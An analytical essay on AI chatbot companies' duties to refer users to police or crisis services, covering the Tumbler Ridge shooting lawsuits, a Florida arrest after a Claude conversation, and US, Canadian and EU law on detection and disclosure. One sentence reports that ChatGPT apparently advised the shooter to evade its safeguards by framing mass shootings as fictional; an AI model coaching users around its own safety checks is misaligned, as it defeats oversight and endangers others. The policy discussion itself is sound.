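A police referral, unlike an alert, gives a user's conversation to people who can arrest them, and the user has no say in it. In 2026, dozens of people sued OpenAI for not referring a user to the police. That same year, deputies in Florida arrested a woman because of a referral from Anthropic.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. She had described scenarios involving gun violence, and staff debated whether to alert the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not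 contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Police said she also injured about 25 people (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

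O'Leary's letter is dated February 26, two days after OpenAI met Canadian ministers in Ottawa. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria some months earlier. Reviewers could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioral experts helped with difficult cases. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police under the new criteria. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to get better at detecting banned users who come back.

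Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the outlet asked OpenAI exactly when the criteria had changed and got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI changed the criteria before the attack, it could have reviewed accounts it had recently banned under the old ones. The letter mentions no such review. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the changes "cold comfort" and argued that companies cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds. In the spring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

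OpenAI's admission that it would now refer the account is damaging, but it doesn't prove that the decision in June was careless. The reviewers did not know what would happen eight months later. Whether they should have seen a serious risk depends on what Van Rootselaar had written, and much of that is still secret. On December 3 a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of court filings that quote the conversations, with narrow redactions. The two sides have not yet agreed how much of the complete logs to make public.

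The conversations also revealed something about her mental health. Corley wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". OpenAI says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Like the 100 referrals in the Raine case, these figures help OpenAI show that ChatGPT attempted to help, but they also show how often its software detected a problem.

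The ban did not address her distress or keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI now alerts parents about such bans, but only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts.

### The Florida arrest

Early on September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she was about to shoot up the sheriff's office. About 20 hours later she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) recounts what followed, based on local coverage of the arrest report. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers judged them serious, and the company contacted the authorities. Officers arrested her at home without incident. She faces up to 15 years in prison on a felony charge of making written threats. The sheriff said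 she had told officers that she used Claude like a diary.

The public account comes from the arrest report, and Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) appeared on October 5. The case may not be unusual. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article, and according to that article's headline, this was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

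If the arrest report is accurate, the referral is easy to defend. The messages identified a target, a weapon and a time, and a California therapist who heard the same words would probably have had to report the patient to the police within 24 hours. But 20 hours after announcing an immediate attack, the woman had not carried it out. A reviewer could infer that she was venting or that she had spent the day arming herself. A therapist could have asked her which it was, but Anthropic's reviewers had only her messages, and the one about the gun made it dangerous to wait for more.

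The felony charge is harder to defend than the referral. She wrote the threat to a chatbot, and the sheriff's office learned of it from Anthropic. Cheon and colleagues point out that some threat laws assume another person received the threat or could see it. Whether words typed only to an AI meet that condition is a separate legal question.

One proposal would require a judge's approval before a conversation that a company reported to the police could be used to punish the user for the conversation itself. Prosecutors could still use it as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules. The proposal is based on a federal law that restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients, so that fear of prosecution doesn't keep people from seeking treatment. The same reasoning applies to someone who tells a chatbot about violent thoughts, although a chatbot conversation is not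 treatment. A company's staff could also report a user with a clearer conscience if they knew that preventing an attack would not automatically mean prosecuting her for what she had typed.

### The emergency exception

The Stored Communications Act is the main US law on when a company may disclose the private messages it stores for its users. Police generally need a warrant to get the contents of these messages, and the company may volunteer them only in certain situations. For example, under 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), a company may give the authorities messages relating to an emergency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

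This exception allows a company to report a user and protects it if it does so in good faith, but does not require it to report. By contrast, Congress requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, whether or not anyone is in immediate danger. Like the U.S. exception, Canadian privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behavior to the police, according to Global News.

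The exception covers disclosure to government bodies. A therapist whose patient threatens someone can call the intended victim, but a chatbot company would need another legal basis to do so, such as the user's consent.

It is unclear whether the act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for messages that one person sends to another, and Cheon and colleagues use it only as a benchmark. OpenAI relied on it when it tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling leaves open whether it could apply. If courts eventually decide that the act doesn't cover chatbots, companies would no longer need its emergency exception, because the act would not forbid disclosure. Users would then depend more on other privacy laws and on the companies' own policies.

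### What six companies tell users

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues reviewed 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI to find out when each company would report a user to the authorities without being asked. They assume that a company should use a conversation only to answer the user, unless it can justify another use.

The criteria come mainly from the rules on confidential counseling and private messages, though some are new. A referral that fails a "required" criterion is unjustified. A "presumptive" criterion allows narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance, and a "recommended" one gives users extra protection.

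| Criterion | Strength | What the documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referral to such harm |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI makes this a condition |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company makes this a condition |
| Human judgment based on facts, with the decisive facts published | Required | Only OpenAI says people decide; no company says which facts are decisive |
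| Suitable recipient | Recommended | Only OpenAI limits police referral to risks to others |
| No more information than necessary | Required | Only Microsoft says it limits the amount |
| Separate control over use in prosecutions | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed |
| Notice to users | Required beforehand, recommended afterward | Only OpenAI describes both its procedure and its criteria; no company says it tells the user afterward |

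OpenAI does best, but this depends on which of its documents takes priority. Its safety notice from April 2026 limits referral to imminent and credible risks to others. Its privacy policy from September lets it share conversations with governments for much broader reasons, including protecting its own property. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the safety notice because it is more specific. If the privacy policy takes priority, no company limits referral to serious or imminent harm. The statement that OpenAI does not refer self-harm cases is also weaker than it looks, because it dates from August 2025 and describes what the company was "currently" doing.

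Anthropic's documents are also easy to misread. Dellinger connected the Florida referral to an exception for imminent physical harm or death. But that exception is in Anthropic's policy on government requests, and in Florida the company initiated the referral. Cheon and colleagues think such referrals fall under a different provision, which covers serious harm to any person or to property. The Florida messages would probably have met the stricter standard of imminent physical harm or death anyway, but a user who reads about that standard could easily think Anthropic has promised to follow it in every case.

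The companies' silence about telling users afterward is hard to excuse on practical grounds. Five of the six have a policy of notifying users when a government requests their data. Google says it will do so after an emergency if it learns that the danger has passed. The companies could also notify users of referrals they start themselves, except when notice would endanger someone or obstruct an investigation.

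The study covers only what companies publish, and a company may make more careful decisions than its policy suggests or ignore the policy altogether. The three people who judged the documents also wrote the study and worked from the same guidelines. They agreed unanimously on 41 of 48 judgments, which shows that they applied the guidelines consistently but not that the guidelines are right. Some of the documents cover a whole company rather than its chatbot specifically. Two of the requirements, human review and publishing the decisive facts, are the researchers' own proposals, so a company that doesn't meet them has not necessarily broken any law.

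Still, the criteria help explain why the two cases differ. The Florida messages meet the usual requirement of imminent harm to an identifiable target. When the target or timing is unclear, Cheon and colleagues would allow a referral only if the conversation shows concrete preparation, such as getting a weapon, and a human reviewer has confirmed that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. Whether Van Rootselaar's messages in June 2025 met that test depends on what the logs contain. OpenAI's current criteria are looser, and Cheon and colleagues worry that they could lead the company to report people for what they might do rather than what they are planning.

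### British Columbia's suit

On September 21, 2026, British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge suit there. Seven families had sued in April, and 30 more suits followed on September 2. Eby blamed the September 2 suits on OpenAI, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

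The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but company leaders declined. This is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's statement in the letter that OpenAI had not identified credible and imminent planning. No court has tested either account. The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care, a replacement school and other public costs, but its complaint does not include a total.

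Three of its eight claims bear directly on what a company should do with a flag:

- OpenAI should have warned the police, as therapists may have to under *Tarasoff*.
- OpenAI let a user it had banned for violent misuse have ChatGPT again, which the province calls negligent entrustment.
- OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did it carelessly.

The third claim could discourage the greater disclosure that Cheon and colleagues want from companies. If a published promise to refer threats creates liability, companies have a reason to promise less.

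In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits by victims and families (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argued that any legal action belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In a later motion, OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The motion became public on December 7 with most of its redactions removed (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*).

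According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has made a similar argument in a Florida lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and also says it could not have known what the gunman planned. The second argument is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases because OpenAI's staff had read some of the conversations and banned the account.

*Tarasoff* itself partly supports OpenAI, because the campus police knew about the threat and still had no duty to warn the victim. The plaintiffs therefore need to persuade the court that providing someone with a chatbot creates a relationship more like a therapist's than a police officer's.

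They may also need an identifiable victim. Public accounts of the June 2025 messages describe gun violence but no named target, and without a named target, California's 1985 statute would protect even a therapist from liability. However, the legislature wrote that protection for psychotherapists, and OpenAI may have trouble claiming it while also denying that it resembles a psychotherapist.

### Should companies have a duty to warn?

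Lior proposes a narrow duty, beginning with conversations that automated systems have flagged as dangerous. Courts would decide case by case whether the company then acted reasonably. Lior considers Tumbler Ridge relatively straightforward, because software had flagged the account and people had reviewed it. A company could sometimes meet the duty by restricting the account or telling an emergency contact instead of calling the police. Lior also sees reasons to extend the duty to self-harm.

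This approach has practical appeal for courts because they could ask whether people at the company responded reasonably to what they knew, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product.

Lior also argues that a duty to warn fits AI companies better than therapists in one respect, because the companies have weaker confidentiality obligations. This is the least convincing part of the proposal, since people can feel betrayed by a disclosure and stop confiding even if the company never promised confidentiality. Some users whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed wrongly believed that health privacy law protected their conversations, and the woman in Florida thought of Claude as a diary.

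#### Devices that report their owners

In *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Eugene Volokh considers an article arguing that AI therapy apps should have a *Tarasoff* duty. He finds the argument legally plausible, though he is skeptical of *Tarasoff* itself. He worries that the same reasoning could require a car to alert the police when its driver seems drunk, or a voice assistant to report a suspicious question.

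Volokh's concern comes from ordinary negligence law. *Tarasoff* is unusual because a therapist can be liable without having contributed to the violence. But courts have long required people to take reasonable care when they supply something that could help another person do harm, and OpenAI supplies ChatGPT as a carmaker supplies cars. British Columbia's entrustment claim is of this kind, so it could succeed even if the court rejects the comparison with therapists. Volokh warns that existing law could push manufacturers into surveillance unless courts or legislatures prevent it.

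The best reply is that chatbot companies already monitor conversations. A duty that applies only after an employee has read a conversation would not require a company to read more of them, but it would give the company a reason to read fewer. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance, just as the Presidential Commission did for researchers who design studies to avoid incidental findings. But a court would then have to decide how much monitoring a company must do, which would broaden the duty. A statute could solve this by limiting the duty to threats that reviewers have read and separately setting a minimum level of monitoring.

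#### False reports

A therapist has a limited number of patients, whereas a chatbot company may have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write about violence in stories, jokes or anger. Suppose that 80 of 800 million weekly users are planning an attack, and that software catches 72 of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, or about 80,000 people. If reviewers dismiss 99% of the false flags and keep every correct one, the company would still report about 800 harmless people along with the 72, so about one report in 12 would be right. These rates are invented, but a real system would have the same difficulty because attacks are rare.

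The majority in *Tarasoff* thought unnecessary warnings did much less harm than mistaken confinement, but a police referral can lead directly to confinement. Requiring an imminent threat and an identifiable target would prevent many false reports, but it would also miss some attackers. No threshold avoids both mistakes. A rule strict enough to protect most people who are only venting might not have covered Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025.

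A referral might also have failed to prevent the shooting, just as the report to the campus police failed to protect Tatiana Tarasoff. Eby says the Tumbler Ridge attack could have been prevented, but the plaintiffs will have to show what the police would have done with a report in June and how that would have affected the attack in February.

#### People who stop confiding

Edwards's homicide estimate gives some support to Justice Clark's fear that a duty to warn would silence dangerous patients, but only where the duty was mandatory. If chatbot users behave like patients, that is a reason for the emergency exception to keep allowing companies to report users without requiring it. But the estimate is indirect. Chatbots also aren't treatment, so driving someone away from one may do less harm than driving a patient away from therapy.

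Cheon and colleagues cite studies which found that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects, and made fewer searches they thought might attract the government's attention, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013. These studies did not measure whether people confide less in chatbots. The Florida arrest gives researchers a chance to test this, because Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, and other journalists told a wide audience that Anthropic reports some users.

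Cheon and colleagues think that publishing narrow criteria would reassure people with no plans to hurt anyone. It might also teach dangerous users what to leave out. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. But the law on therapists' duty to warn is public, and patients still tell therapists about violent plans. Cheon and colleagues propose that companies publish the kinds of facts that decide a case, but not how the software detects them.

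Users who dislike one company's rules can also switch to another. OpenAI says that after a series of safer replies, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version of ChatGPT and wrote that she would use a different AI. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI offers this as evidence that its safeguards worked, but the drop also meant the company could see much less of what she was thinking. Eby's proposal for one minimum reporting threshold across Canada would reduce the advantage of moving to a laxer company, but it would not cover people who run an AI model on their own computers, where no reviewer sees what they write.

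## 2025 and 2026: what the law requires once distress is detected

The US emergency exception permits a company to report a user in danger, but does not require it to do anything for a user in distress. Since 2025, twelve states have passed laws that require the operators of certain chatbots to look for signs of suicidal thinking and respond to them. A bill before Canada's Parliament would also make companies publish how they decide whether to call the police. Older privacy laws apply to the detection of these signs, because a company's guess about a user's mental health can count as that user's health data. The company may need consent to make the guess and may have to give it to the user on request.

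### Detect and respond

Companion chatbot laws are already in force in New York, California and Hawaii, and laws in nine more states take effect in 2027, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. All twelve require a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or talks of self-harm and referring that user to crisis services. A company without such a protocol usually may not offer the chatbot in the state.

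The laws differ in which chatbots they cover. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers chatbots that give human-like replies, can sustain a relationship and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. People use ChatGPT for work but also confide in it, so the exemption probably doesn't apply to it.

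New York's law is narrower. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general assistant could argue that its product isn't covered, even when a lonely user treats it as a friend.

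In spring 2026 Oregon and Washington passed their own versions, which Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets beside California's.

| Law | Chatbots covered | Required protocol | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | Those designed to simulate a lasting relationship | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm; referral to a crisis service | None to the state |
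| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Evidence-based measurement of suicidal thoughts; referral; prevention of suicide and self-harm content | Protocol on the company's website; from July 2027, a yearly report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention with the number of referrals |
| Oregon SB 1546, from January 2027 | Similar to New York's | Evidence-based detection of suicidal or self-harm thoughts and intent; referral to the 988 crisis line; further intervention if the user continues | Protocol and yearly number of referrals, published online |
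| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Reasonable methods of detection, including for eating disorders; referral; measures against content that encourages self-harm | Protocol and yearly number of referrals, published online |

In all four states, a user whose message shows suicidal thoughts should get a referral to a crisis service. A helpline banner like Anthropic's would probably meet this requirement. Neither SB 243 nor the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires the company to tell the user that software flagged the message, that it kept a record, or that an employee read the conversation. Gluck lists no such duty in Oregon or Washington either.

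#### Counting referrals

The number of referrals is a poor measure of how well a company detects risk. If each flag in the earlier worked example led to one referral, a company using the less specific classifier would report 11,335 referrals per million users. A company with a tenth as many false alarms would report 2,349, although it had found the same 1,350 people. California's Office of Suicide Prevention could not tell from these totals which company had the better system, and might think the first was helping more people.

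The totals also omit anyone the software misses. *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article by Hanson published by the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a test in which a user wondered about death but not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. The article argues that such misses will make companies' reports inaccurate. But a referral count can be accurate and still leave out these users, because it includes only the referrals a company made. A more useful report would include the results of an independent test with known cases.

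Hanson also objects that California's SB 243 doesn't define "evidence-based methods" and that no widely validated method can predict suicide at scale outside a clinic. The lack of such a method is a good reason for caution about Oregon's law, which requires companies to detect intent. It is less of a problem for SB 243, which requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts, not to predict suicide attempts. Companies could test a classifier for suicidal thoughts by comparing its flags with consenting users' answers to a standard questionnaire.

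#### When the first referral doesn't work

OpenAI says ChatGPT told Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help. SB 243 took effect after his death. In a similar case today, a company could include a hundred helpline notices in its report to the state. The law does not explicitly require the company to try anything else, although it does require a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content.

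Oregon's law deals with this problem more directly. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information, the company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot intervenes further. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis. Gluck points out that Oregon does not define the additional intervention. It could mean a longer conversation about safety, an offer to contact a friend or a call from a clinician. This flexibility is sensible while there is so little evidence about what works, but a company could also comply by showing a second banner with only slightly more text.

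#### Enforcement

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user might therefore be able to sue over a missing referral, but would have to show that it injured them. SB 243 also doesn't remove a company's duties under other laws, so following its protocol would not automatically defeat a negligence claim like the Raines'.

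New York's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), an index of the law's five sections, lists one on enforcement but none on reporting.

Newer laws concentrate on children. In October 2026, New York banned certain "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18, effective January 1, 2027. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the banned features include messages encouraging secrecy, which the Raines allege ChatGPT sent their son. California's governor signed a law in September that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. Unlike a count of referrals, an audit could show how many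 at-risk children a system misses.

No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), which argues for one. The paper cites an October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably recommend a hotline or a professional to teenagers in crisis. That finding does not prove that OpenAI broke a state law, because a company can also make the referral through a separate notice.

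### Publish the criteria

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* describes the bill's rule on police referrals as a direct response to the shooting.

Bill C-34 would not require chatbot companies to make referrals to the police. Each regulated company would have to submit a "digital safety plan" to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish it. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the plan would include the company's "criteria and processes, if any", for telling the police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious bodily harm. It would also include statistics on the company's referrals. Because of the words "if any", a company that never contacts the police could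 apparently comply by saying so.

If the bill had been law in June 2025, Canadians could have read OpenAI's referral threshold before the attack and objected to it. OpenAI could still have decided not to report Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. Publishing the threshold would meet one of the main demands Cheon and colleagues make of AI companies. But neither Osler nor the government lists a duty to tell users afterward that a company referred them.

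According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the Commission would also issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police that someone may kill or seriously harm another person. This is the closest the bill comes to the national reporting threshold that British Columbia's premier wants. The guidelines would give companies a common standard, but the government does not describe them as a duty to report.

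#### Interrupting the conversation

A separate part of the bill would require a chatbot service to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to seriously hurt someone. The service would also have to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that an automated crisis response alone would not be enough.

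This is stricter than the American referral rules, and it could help a user whom the chatbot is drawing further into a crisis. But more than half of Koko's reluctant users said they just wanted to chat, and the adults Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were sharply divided over being connected to a human right away. The rule does little harm if "interrupt" means showing a message and then letting the user continue. If it means ending the conversation, some users may learn to avoid saying that they are suicidal. None of the trials of crisis messages tested whether this happens, so regulators should ask for evidence before choosing the stricter reading.

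The government says the bill would not make companies proactively monitor all harmful content. The crisis rule would still require some automated detection, because a chatbot service can't interrupt a conversation about suicide without detecting it. The rule would not necessarily require human review or a permanent record.

On December 5, 2026, the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Much of the argument has been about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its definition of hate speech. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes a Conservative MP who said that the government itself estimates the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to begin issuing rules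 and guidance. The first safety plans are therefore unlikely before 2028. Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

### Treat inferences as health data

Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 partly to protect health information HIPAA leaves out. HIPAA generally doesn't cover chatbot conversations. The act protects information linked to a person that identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. It expressly covers health information a company infers from other data, for example with machine learning. A company needs consent to make such an inference unless the inference is necessary to provide a product or service the person requested.

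Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from processing health data unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice of the EU interprets "health data" broadly. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy medicines reveal health data even when the customer is only probably the one who will take them. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the ban on processing sensitive data can apply whether or not the information is correct. By this reasoning, a flag that wrongly marks a novelist as suicidal is still health data about her.

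The exceptions don't fit suicide monitoring well. One is explicit consent, which users must be able to refuse. Another covers emergencies in which someone's life is in danger, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and most chatbot users are capable. A third applies if a national or EU law authorizes the monitoring for a substantial public interest. These limits help explain why Facebook kept its suicide-detection software out of the EU.

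#### Detection and data minimization

From January 2027, Washington State will require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts, but its privacy act restricts inferences about mental health. A company could reasonably argue that detection is necessary for the service its user asked for, because the state will not let it offer the chatbot otherwise. That argument is weaker for reusing the resulting flags to train a new model.

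Hanson describes a wider conflict between mandatory detection and data minimization, the principle that a company should collect and keep only the data it needs. To detect risk well, a company has to analyze conversations closely and keep sensitive information. Developers also want realistic clinical text for training, but removing the 18 kinds of identifier that HIPAA lists often removes context the model needs. If they leave the context in, an AI model may be able to identify people by the way they write. Users who withdraw consent may also be the ones whose conversations would teach the model most about suicide risk.

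The conflict is real, but a referral requires much less data than this suggests. To comply with SB 243's referral and reporting rules, a company could scan each message as it arrives, show a helpline, add one to a running total and keep nothing about the user. The law forbids user identifiers in the yearly report. Oregon's rule on further intervention requires a little more data, because the system has to record that it already gave this person a referral, though it may only have to keep that record until the conversation ends.

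Checking whether the flags are right is the hardest part to reconcile with data minimization, because a company has to keep the flags and connect them to what later happened to people. Following up only with users who consent would reduce the conflict, though the results might not apply fully to those who decline.

### Let people see what was inferred

Suppose a novelist in France used a chatbot in March to write a scene about suicide. Software flagged the conversation, and an employee read it and dismissed the flag. In June the novelist asks the company for all the data it holds about her. The company could send only her account details and chat history, or it could also include a line such as "flagged for suicide risk on March 3; reviewed by staff; no further action".

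If the company still has the flag and can connect it to her, Article 15 of the GDPR generally entitles her to the second reply. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on access requests, a person can ask for inferred data, including the results of a health assessment. She is also entitled to know why the company processed the data, how long it will keep them, and who received them. The company normally has a month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex.

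The company might have grounds for leaving something out:

- It no longer has the flag. The right covers what a company holds when it answers, so a system that shows a banner and deletes the flag leaves nothing to disclose. A company may not delete the flag just to avoid answering her.
- It cannot identify her in the records. This may be true of properly anonymous research data, but not of a flag on her account.
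- The answer would reveal trade secrets or someone else's personal data. This could justify withholding details of how the classifier works or the reviewer's name, but not normally the flag itself.
- National law restricts access to protect a criminal investigation. This might delay an answer about a police referral, but it hardly applies to a dismissed flag about suicide.

Britain, which kept the access right after leaving the EU, has another exemption for health data whose disclosure would probably seriously harm someone's physical or mental health. An organization that isn't a health professional must consult one before using this exemption. Whether it applies depends on the particular person, so the possible rise in suicidal thoughts in the DISCOVER trial wouldn't justify claiming it for every flag. The novelist, for example, is unlikely to be harmed by learning that software misread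 her chapter.

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents a similar right against larger companies, which have 45 days to answer and may be able to extend that by another 45. Its definition of personal information covers inferences that a company uses to create a profile of someone, including their "psychological trends". The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must disclose inferences they generate internally, but need not reveal the trade secrets behind them.

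The word "profile" gives a company more room to argue in California than in France. The company could say that the flag described a conversation and only triggered a helpline banner, so the flag was never part of a profile of the user. That argument is plausible for a single flag used once, but it would be much weaker if the company counted flags on her account over several months and used the total to decide whether to alert her trusted contact.

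An access request is poorly suited to a crisis because the answer may take weeks. It is better than an unrequested message at respecting the right not to know, because the user has chosen to ask. But someone who asks for an old chat history may not expect to find a suicide label in it, so the company should explain what the label means and how often such labels are wrong. Both the GDPR and California law let people ask a company to correct inaccurate data, so the novelist could dispute the label once she knew about it.

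#### Emotion recognition in the EU

People can ask to see a flag only if they suspect that one exists. The EU's AI Act goes further for "emotion recognition" systems. It requires companies that use them to inform the people exposed to them, except in some lawful uses against crime. The act set this duty to begin on August 2, 2026.

However, the duty does not cover ordinary text. The act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which come from a person's physical or behavioral characteristics. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the act's prohibited practices include analyzing how someone types in this definition, but not analyzing the content of what they write. A chatbot that infers despair from a tremor in a user's voice would therefore trigger the duty, while one that infers it from the words of a typed message would not. This distinction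 is poorly suited to chatbots, since what people write can reveal more about their mental state than how they sound.

New York's companion law includes text in its definition of emotion recognition. But it uses the term only to describe which systems count as AI companions, so the definition does not give users a right to be told that software has assessed their mood.

### Users, the state and third parties

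Companies owe most of these duties to the user. In an emergency they must give the user a crisis referral, and privacy law can also give users a say over whether the company infers their mental state and let them get a copy of the inference on request. The GDPR also requires a general privacy notice. But neither the state laws on detection nor the privacy laws generally require a company to tell a particular user, without being asked, that it flagged them or that an employee read their messages.

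California will receive referral totals and protocols from companies, but not the names of people in crisis. Canada's regulator would receive similar information about risk and police referrals. These reporting duties let officials supervise companies without making officials responsible for individual users.

Neither SB 243 nor New York's AI companion law gives parents, friends or possible victims a right to a warning, and C-34 would let companies set their own criteria for telling the police. A duty to potential victims would have to come from elsewhere, such as the *Tarasoff* claim that British Columbia has asked a federal court in California to accept.

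## Applying the clinical and research rules to an AI developer today

New state laws have given chatbot developers some duties that social networks never had. But developers still owe users much less than clinicians owe patients, and users give much less detailed consent to monitoring than research participants do.

| | Clinicians | Researchers | Social networks | Chatbot developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
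| Source of the duty | Agreeing to treat the patient | The private access that participants allow, and research ethics rules | Mostly company policy | Company policy, privacy law and, in some states, chatbot laws |
| Must they look? | Yes, with ordinary professional skill | No, but they must plan for what their methods are likely to reveal | No | For suicidal thoughts and self-harm in states with chatbot laws |
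| Threshold for acting | Anything important to the patient's care; a serious threat before warning others | A verified finding of likely health importance | The company's own view of the risk | Suicidal thoughts for a crisis referral; mostly the company's own criteria for other steps |
| Who learns of it | The patient, and others mainly in an emergency | The participant | Often the user, sometimes the police | Often the user; sometimes a parent, a chosen contact or the police |
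| Consent | To treatment, with exceptions to confidentiality | To the study, with a choice of findings to receive | Terms of use | Terms of use; a separate choice for linked accounts and trusted contacts |
| Follow-up | The next appointment | Referral to a doctor | Usually none | Rarely described, though the user may be back within hours |
| Sanction | Lawsuits and loss of license | Action by regulators and funders, sometimes lawsuits | Few that concern suicide monitoring | Penalties or lawsuits under some state laws; negligence claims remain undecided |

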